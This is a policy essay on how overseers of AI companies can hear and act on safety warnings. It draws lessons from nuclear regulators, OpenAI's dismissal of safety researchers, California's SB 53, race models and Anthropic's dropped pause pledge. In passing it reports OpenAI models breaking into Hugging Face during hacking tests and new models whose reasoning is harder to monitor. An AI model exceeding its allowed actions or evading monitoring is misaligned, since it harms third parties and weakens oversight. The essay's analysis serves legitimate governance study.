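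As part of its plan to restart the reactor, FirstEnergy agreed to an independent review of the plant's safety culture. The consultants interviewed 88 people, observed more than 50 meetings and other activities, and surveyed 661 of the 830 permanent staff. They reported the results in *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (Performance, Safety, and Health Associates, 2003).

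Most employees thought the organisation valued safety highly, and many said they had never had trouble raising a concern. But many said managers still gave mixed messages about safety and production. For example, managers told employees to tighten and test valves when the employees would have preferred to repack them. Managers rated the plant's attention to safety higher than other staff did, a gap the consultants had not usually found at other nuclear plants.

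The consultants also noticed that when senior managers attended meetings, junior staff seldom volunteered information, suggested alternatives or questioned assumptions, even without being threatened. People exchanged more information when the senior managers were absent.

The review took place almost a year after the discovery, when the plant was closed and had new managers, so it is weak evidence about the atmosphere while the steel was corroding. But it does suggest a simple precaution for overseers of AI companies, which is to hold some meetings with researchers without executives present, as chairs of bank risk committees do with their risk officers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, would probably hear more that way than if executives attended every meeting.

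### Millstone and the safety conscious work environment

At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, workers had more reason to keep quiet. The operating licence for one of its three reactors required workers to let used fuel cool for 150 hours after shutdown before moving it into the storage pool. They often moved it sooner. They also routinely moved the whole core into the pool, adding more heat than the cooling system was designed to handle.

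All three Millstone reactors closed in early 1996. One reopened after more than two years, another after more than three, and the third never did. The owner, the NRC and an independent contractor each investigated, and found that problems had accumulated because workers feared retaliation if they reported them. In a 1997 survey, 39% of the plant's workers said they knew a colleague who had suffered for raising a concern.

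The motive again looks more like a wish to save time and money than fear of scandal, although retaliation also kept embarrassing facts from the regulator. But according to Lochbaum, the NRC knew about the refuelling practice and tolerated it until its own inspector general objected.

After Millstone, the NRC paid more attention to what it calls a safety conscious work environment, in which employees can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC cannot directly make employees feel safe, but it can act on signs that they don't. It has sent warning letters to plants after a rise in complaints, fined owners for individual acts of retaliation, and ordered them to survey their staff. It made Millstone's owner hire an outside firm to oversee its employee concerns programme, which let workers report problems without going through their supervisors.

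Two of the remedies would be easy to copy. At the South Texas Project, the NRC ordered the owner to consider employees' opinions when appraising their supervisors. At Salem and Hope Creek in New Jersey, the owner created an executive board to check proposed punishments, promotions and transfers, so that nobody would suffer for raising a safety concern.

Lochbaum thinks these interventions worked, and his judgment is more credible because he is one of the NRC's critics. Several of the plants later had safety problems, but from causes such as poor maintenance and faulty equipment. But the NRC intervened when conditions were at their worst, so some plants would probably have improved anyway. Nobody compared them with similar plants that the NRC left alone.

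The approach is also limited, because employees can be free to raise concerns while managers do nothing about them. Consultants at Davis-Besse found that people at every level, including top executives, confused this freedom to speak, known as a safety conscious work environment, with a good safety culture.

### Fear inside the regulator

The NRC had trouble following its own advice. Lochbaum compared surveys of NRC staff with the nuclear plant results that had worried the agency.

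| Organisation and year | Share of staff | What they thought might bring retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salem and Hope Creek, 2003 | 6% | Using the plant's internal reporting channels |
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | 7% | Raising a concern |
| San Onofre, 2010 | About 25% of those interviewed | Taking a concern to the NRC |
| NRC, 2010 | 8% | Disclosing a suspected breach of the law |
| NRC, 2015 | 13% | Disclosing a suspected breach of the law |
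| NRC, 2012 | 39% | Telling a supervisor the truth |

The questions differed, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The 39% who "did not believe" they could report the truth safely may include some who were unsure. Lochbaum gives no figures for other federal agencies, so it is hard to say whether the NRC was unusual.

The NRC had formal procedures for disagreement, but in 2012 only 15% of staff were willing to file a "differing professional opinion", which challenges a position the agency has already adopted. Of those who used another procedure in 2013 to withhold their agreement from a document, 75% thought it had hurt their performance appraisals and 63% said managers had excluded them from work. These percentages would fit six and five people out of eight, so they may describe only a handful of employees. Three-quarters of senior and middle managers thought well of the agency's procedures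 for handling disagreement, compared with less than half of other staff.

The NRC sells no electricity and launches no products, so a rush to market cannot explain these results. They are probably the best evidence from nuclear power that a cautious organisation can discourage its own critics. But the NRC also forced plant owners to treat their critics better, so overseers may be able to protect dissent at the companies they supervise even when they handle it badly internally.

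### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

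OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken the trust their work required. It also told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that there had been a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not disclose what they were. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

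The three answered on 8 October with an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory groups at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and describe what they believe lay behind each dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. According to the letter, the company was still working out its policies during the investigation, and he did his best to follow them.
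- Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable to human and AI monitors. He says he discussed this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

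Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can break a rule about information while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people it finds troublesome. The main factual dispute is whether the rules were clear at the time. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the researchers violated "clear policies", whereas the letter describes norms that changed without warning. OpenAI could help settle this by showing the committee the written rules in force at the time and the messages it says broke them.

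If OpenAI silenced anyone, caution about leaks is the motive with the most support, because the company's own explanation is about control of information. It had recent reason to worry, since The Information had reported on 1 September that Astra was harder to monitor. Preparing for a stock-market listing might have made the company even stricter, but there is no direct evidence that this affected the dismissals.

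Haste may also explain the firings. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and the work he describes might have stopped the company from using some profitable designs. According to the letter, Korbak had also investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, so he knew a good deal about a weakness in OpenAI's newest product. But OpenAI had brought in METR and let it publish a detailed report in August, which a company determined to hide its faults would be unlikely to do. If OpenAI is lenient towards employees who share similar information with commercial partners, that would suggest that leaks were a pretext.

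The dismissals could frighten other employees whatever the real reason was. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the NRC concluded that the security department had a "chilled" atmosphere because some staff believed that two supervisors had lost their jobs for raising concerns. OpenAI's employees have even less information, because the company has kept the details private. This secrecy may protect the company from a lawsuit and the three dismissed employees from public accusations, but their former colleagues must guess which conversations with outsiders could get them fired.

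There is some evidence against a general climate of fear. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a public petition about pacing AI development, and the three fired employees say the company had encouraged open disagreement until that week. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports both their view that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken and the company's denial. A confidential survey of the remaining safety staff, run by someone other than their managers, would be more informative than either account.

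OpenAI replied publicly to the letter, but the committee to which the three had addressed it did not. The public does not know whether the committee reviewed the dismissals before or after they happened. This is a poor sign but not conclusive, since directors often handle personnel matters in private. The committee had good reason to look into the dismissals. If Balesni is right that board members knew about his work, they could say whether he had permission. Christiano, who had joined the committee about three weeks earlier, wanted outsiders to judge developers by behaviour they can verify, but they cannot do that here.

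The letter asks OpenAI to keep its 12 September promise of continuing, employee-like access for independent evaluators, avoid designs that make models harder to monitor, and explain how staff may work with outside safety groups. If OpenAI now gives METR less access, the fear that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to shut outsiders out will look justified, whereas more access would make its explanation easier to believe.

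### A reorganised team and a resignation

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team is narrower than the headlines suggested. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in other teams had taken over subjects such as biology and hacking. OpenAI told Constantin that it has research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides appear to agree on much of the arrangement but disagree about whether it amounts to disbanding a team. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

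Nobody seems to have lost a job in the change, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI intended it to silence anyone. Constantin's article describes it as streamlining before a stock-market listing, which would be a kind of caution about the company itself. Placing specialists inside the teams that build models might even help, because they would learn about problems sooner.

The arrangement does make the flow of bad news depend heavily on the head of safety. Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. Specialists who report to the head of safety may wonder how much they can safely disagree, even if that executive treats them fairly. The committee could reduce the problem by hearing from each specialist directly.

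An Anthropic researcher resigned on 8 September 2026 to draw public attention to what the researcher considered irresponsible AI development, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The article does not accuse Anthropic of gagging or punishing the researcher, so on present evidence this was a protest, not a case of silencing. The complaint was apparently about haste. But a critic who resigns can speak more freely in public and no longer sees what happens inside the company, so overseers still lose a source of information.

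### Earlier fights over what staff may say

OpenAI had tried to restrict criticism long before the bankers arrived. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

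Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained similar terms. Within about a week, OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not enforce the promise.

Those terms clearly show caution about the institution, since they protected the company's reputation and did nothing to get products out faster. But some of the documents date from April 2023, when Toner and McCauley, the directors most worried about AI harm, were still on the board. They did not stop the managers, who did not need cautious overseers to make them secretive.

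Google DeepMind's restrictions were aimed mainly at competitors. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing current and former researchers, that the company had made research harder to publish and imposed a six-month wait on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT for fear of seeming to retaliate against a rival. Google DeepMind said its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said it does not block papers about security flaws and routinely publishes them after warning the developers concerned.

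Delaying a paper by six months may do little harm if it describes a faster training method, which rivals would mostly use to compete. The delay does more harm if the paper describes a fault that rivals' models share. Both kinds of paper can reveal how a company's systems work, so a reviewer told to guard trade secrets might hold back both.

The allegations against Meta involve lawyers most directly. In September 2025 current and former employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said the lawyers became stricter after 2021, when former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal studies of how Meta's products harmed teenagers. By their account, the lawyers discouraged researchers from collecting evidence that children under 13 were using the headsets, because the company might then have to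 act on it.

Meta called this a false narrative built from a few selected documents, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects such as young people's safety and well-being since the start of 2022. It also pointed out that privacy laws require companies to delete data collected from young children without a parent's consent. The privacy argument is reasonable for some of the recordings. The number of approved studies is less persuasive because it doesn't show what the lawyers removed from them or which studies researchers never proposed.

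If the allegations are true, Meta learned the wrong lesson from its leak. Haugen's documents hurt the company because they contained its own studies, so its lawyers could reduce the legal danger by making sure fewer such studies existed. An AI company could respond to a leak about a dangerous model in the same way. I worry less that this would happen out of malice than that it would become routine, since each lawyer could be giving a client sound advice.

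 The harm would come from the absence of anyone whose job was to ask what the company no longer knew.

### When secrecy protects safety

Some restrictions on what employees say make the public safer. A researcher who finds a way past a model's defences should not publish the method before engineers have fixed them, and nobody should publish a test that also serves as instructions for making a weapon. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack involved another company's systems, whose weaknesses OpenAI had no right to reveal.

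Outside evaluators depend on confidentiality too. A developer will show METR an unreleased model only if it trusts METR and its own staff to keep the details private. If employees shared whatever they thought important, managers might let outsiders see less. Korbak and colleagues accept that some information needs protection, so Balesni removed details from his documents and the letter asks for clear rules.

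One way to tell whether a secrecy rule protects the public or the company is to check whom a researcher may still tell about a fault. A rule that protects the public can keep the details of an attack out of the newspapers while letting the researcher describe them to the safety committee, a regulator and an approved evaluator. If the rule bars the researcher from telling those people too, it mainly protects the company. OpenAI's old exit agreements did badly on this test, while a short delay to let another developer fix a flaw does well. The October dismissals are harder to classify. METR was an approved evaluator, but OpenAI has not disclosed what Korbak told METR or whether he had permission.

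Cautious organisations have also created ways for staff to object. Nuclear plants have employee concerns programmes, and in October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that included an anonymous hotline. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns. A lawyer who fears scandal has a selfish reason to support such channels, because an employee who gets an answer inside the company is less likely to call a journalist. But the NRC's experience suggests that such channels do little good if people expect to suffer for using them.

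### What California's law protects

California gave some of these promises legal force in SB 53, an AI law that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

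If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them even without the report, so a vague reference to lost trust would be a weak defence.

The largest developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously, update them monthly on the status of their report, and inform the company's officers and directors of such reports every quarter. This gives directors a source of information that does not depend on the chief executive's willingness to share it. The duty to inform does not specifically cover Anthropic's trustees, who are not directors, or Kolter and Christiano, who only observe the meetings of OpenAI's corporate board. Both companies could voluntarily send them the same reports.

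SB 53's protection has large gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may not be covered. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who can address the problem, but does not mention journalists or outside evaluators. Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for the way he talked to METR. If that was the reason, SB 53 might not protect him, even though OpenAI had asked METR to find out what had gone wrong.

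## Does slowing one developer help if its rivals do not slow?

Even if a warning reaches the overseers and they want to hold a model back, managers can object that rivals will not wait, so a pause would give the lead to a less careful developer. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this reason, among others, for dropping its promise to pause.

The objection that slowing one developer does not help if its rivals continue is weak against a short pause by a company that is clearly ahead, and stronger against a long one. A pause reduces the risk of accidents with the company's own systems, whatever rivals do. But leads are now about as long as the pauses people propose, so a longer slowdown probably needs rules that bind rivals too.

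### The argument and the replies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the usual argument against slowing alone, which is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everybody, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence.

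Philosophers and economists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute these payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that racing increases the risk of a catastrophe that would hit the racer too, and makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not be in anyone's interest.

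The harm from losing the lead also depends on who takes it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but put OpenAI first for risk assessment. If a pause at Anthropic let OpenAI move ahead, the world might be little worse off, but that would be harder to say if xAI moved ahead instead.

Slowing one developer reduces some risks even if its rivals do not slow. If OpenAI had stopped its hacking tests on 27 June, its models would not have broken into Hugging Face, however much progress its competitors made. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If one developer halves its own risk and the others change nothing, the total falls modestly, to 8.7%.

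A careful leader may also influence its rivals. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first, and the idea later informed laws such as California's SB 53. The timing supports this account, although Anthropic is judging its own influence. However, the practice that spread was publishing a safety policy, and no developer has yet shown that a pause spreads in the same way.

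### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

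A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1, and neither knows who is ahead. Both have set their safety at 50%, and one considers cutting it by a percentage point. The cut would raise its chance of winning by about one point. A win is worth 0.5 to the team, since half of its wins would end in disaster, so the gain is about 0.005. But the cut would also make its AI one point more dangerous in the half of races it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both teams set their safety at any higher level, either one would gain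 by cutting its own slightly.

The general formula for this case is

s = µ ÷ (e × n),

where s is the safety level each team chooses (at most 1), µ is the range of capabilities, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. With five teams, safety falls to 20% and the risk rises to 80%. If the two teams disliked losing only half as much, or if capability mattered twice as much, both would choose full safety. Knowledge makes things worse. If both teams in the original example know each other's capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

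These results depend on the assumptions that there is one winner, that winning matters a great deal, that cutting safety increases speed, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The last assumption is plainly false for accidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

Armstrong and colleagues look for safety levels that no team wants to change, so they do not ask what happens if one team commits to full safety. Their assumptions still imply an answer for the two-team example.

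| What the rival does | Risk of disaster if the first team stays at 50% safety | Risk if the first team commits to full safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes no precautions | 94% | 100% |
| Stays at 50% safety | 50% | 44% |
| Chooses whatever level suits it best | 50% | 12% |

Slowing down unilaterally makes matters worse only against the reckless rival. A rival that weighs its own risks would become more careful against a slower opponent, because it would no longer need to cut corners to win. It would raise its safety to about 82% and win two races out of three. The team that committed to slowing down would lose more often, but its own average score would still rise from 0.25 points to 0.33.

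This result applies to two teams that believe each other. A developer with several competitors cannot make all of them relax by slowing down, because they would still worry about each other.

There is some experimental evidence that fear of falling behind encourages unsafe development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices came from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and not just from willingness to take risks. A leader's pause might therefore reduce the pressure on its rival to cut corners, but if the pause lasted long enough for the rival to overtake,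 the former leader would face that pressure instead.

The risk in the experiment fell only on the participant who took it. *To regulate or not* (2019), a later race model in which safe development is slower and more expensive, makes the same assumption. Real developers can pass much of the harm on to the public, so they have less reason to be careful than the players in either study.

### How long does a lead last?

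A developer that pauses loses its lead only if the pause lasts longer than the lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, took to match the scores of closed ones. As of 3 December 2026, the score of the best open-weight model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched one that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights were released a month before, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

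Other estimates of the gap differ. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found gaps of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

The table shows what would be left of each lead if the leader stopped completely and its rivals continued at their usual speed.

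| Lead at the start | After a 60-day pause | After a 90-day pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 days (Kimi at release) | 4 days ahead | 26 days behind |
| 93 days (Kimi on 3 December) | 33 days ahead | 3 days ahead |
| About 120 days (Epoch AI's average) | 60 days ahead | 30 days ahead |
| 177 days (Ergo) | 117 days ahead | 87 days ahead |

So a leader could pause for two months and probably stay ahead of every open-weight model, but three months would use up nearly all of its current lead. Rivals with closed models may be closer behind. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported October scores on a different index of 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi, and 53 each for models from OpenAI and Google. A developer that is level with a rival would fall 60 days behind if it stopped for 60 days. But Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier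 with private models, which would give the leader more time than the public figures suggest.

The best-known proposal for a wait of 60 to 90 days, from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, would slow a developer much less than a complete stop. It would apply only to using a new model to help build the next one, and researchers could keep using older models in the meantime. If the new model made research 20% faster, the developer would lose 12 days' worth of work during a 60-day wait and 18 days' worth during a 90-day wait. If it doubled the speed of research, the developer would lose 60 to 90 days' worth. The loss would therefore be smallest now and largest when AI can speed up its own development the most, which is also when the wait would matter most.

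Anthropic has already delayed its next major model on its own, postponing the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the aim was better security and alignment, and that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects. Six weeks is a little under half of the 93-day lead. Investors did not seem to mind the delay; *AI* (Parekh, 2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

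### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot promise to follow alone.

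Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and by the time slower laboratory studies had finished, more powerful models were available.
- Governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety.
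- One company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

The third reason is the strongest. If nobody can build a safeguard, promising to wait for it means promising to stop indefinitely. The first reason is less convincing, because doubt about whether a model is dangerous is normally a reason for caution. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. Its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies, but it could still follow its own rule.

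Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If it develops a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has better protection. Because leads are around three months, the first condition will rarely hold for long. The second requires detailed knowledge of what rivals do in private.

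Anthropic's board and trust both took part in the change. Under the policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who carries out the policy, propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic's announcement does not describe the trustees' advice. The trust had not yet chosen a majority of the directors. One board member defended the new version as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him up because he knows he will not resist the Sirens otherwise. A commitment to pause is likewise most useful when managers want to break it.

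Version 3.0 gave the overseers one new power over the regular reports that Anthropic must publish on the risks of its models. The chief executive and the scaling officer normally approve these reports, but the board and the trust must both explicitly approve a report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the danger anyway. This is the closest the trustees come to a veto, but the board can amend the policy that grants it. Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by late May.

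Critics saw the change as a retreat. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now doubted every developer's safety commitments. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected that the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current chatbots.

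On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI even though it warns that such systems could escape human control. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) lists the organisers' specific charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

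The charge about the pause is accurate, but the statement is weaker evidence that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals. The statement's organisers say those rivals are in the same race, and they single out Anthropic because it sells itself as the safe one. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a company spokesperson said Anthropic had tried to make companies compete on safety by showing that a careful developer can also succeed commercially. The delay in November gives that answer some support, but Anthropic was free to decide against it.

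### Attempts to slow everyone

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would join a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. The company offered arms-control treaties as a loose model and said each company would need a credible way to show it had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who later signed the November statement, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call for a pause was genuine.

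On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pacing is a milder aim than pausing. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to keeping the brakes in working order and not attaching a rocket engine.

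Amodei took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and outlined a law at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government control over the pace of the most advanced development. He still opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely.

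The speed limit is the wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own but wants a law before it accepts the longer one. The difference is a fair measure of how much competition affects a company that says it wants to slow down.

According to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own figures.

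Sharing such figures is risky because, as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out, a developer that learns a rival is close behind may speed up. But companies cannot agree on a limit without knowing roughly where each of them stands, so they probably need to share the figures when they make the agreement rather than long before it.

The main political objection is that these rules would protect the companies that propose them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted in September that Amodei wanted to set the pace of a race his own company was winning. Karpf also doubted that the industry should regulate itself. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

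Whether the objection is right depends on the rule. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company a larger share of its budget, so they favour big developers unless the law exempts small ones. An equal waiting period keeps developers in their existing order. A cap on capability works against the leader, because followers can keep catching up until they reach the cap. At its current distance, Kimi would take about three months to catch up with a leader held at the cap.

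Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), suggested that the company with the best model agree not to use it for research on more advanced AI, while everyone else could. This would slow the leader without entrenching it. It would also let less careful developers use the strongest model for that research, and they might soon build something better. Howard does not want to slow AI, and he proposed the rule to test whether people who say they do are sincere.

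### What overseers can do, and what only a common rule can

A company's own overseers can act on facts that legislators did not foresee. A well-informed committee might have halted OpenAI's July tests, but Amodei's speed limit would not have applied to them, because it covers using a model to build its successor, not testing it. If a law makes a company wait, overseers can also check that engineers use the time to repair faults.

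Overseers are also well placed to question the race argument when managers use it. Every developer can claim that its rivals would go ahead anyway, and a manager who wants to release a model has a motive to believe it. A trustee could ask which rival would benefit from a delay, how far behind it is, whether it is less careful, and what the company would do with the extra time. If the nearest reckless competitor is three months behind and engineers need four weeks to fix a known fault, the race does not justify releasing the model without the fix.

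Anthropic's trustees cannot slow xAI or DeepSeek. If they insisted on a six-month pause, the company would probably lose its lead, and they might also lose the staff, as OpenAI's directors nearly did in 2023. A rule that applies to every developer removes much of that pressure, because a careful company no longer loses market position by being careful. It also reaches developers whose own overseers are weak or absent. To do so, it needs inspectors, a measure that companies cannot easily game, and the agreement of at least two governments that distrust each other.

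Overseers can influence such rules through their own company's lobbying. The organisers of the November statement allege that Anthropic has lobbied to weaken safety bills, while Amodei wrote that he wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's trustees are entitled to ask for the company's lobbying records and could use them to check whether its lobbyists are asking for what Amodei says he wants.
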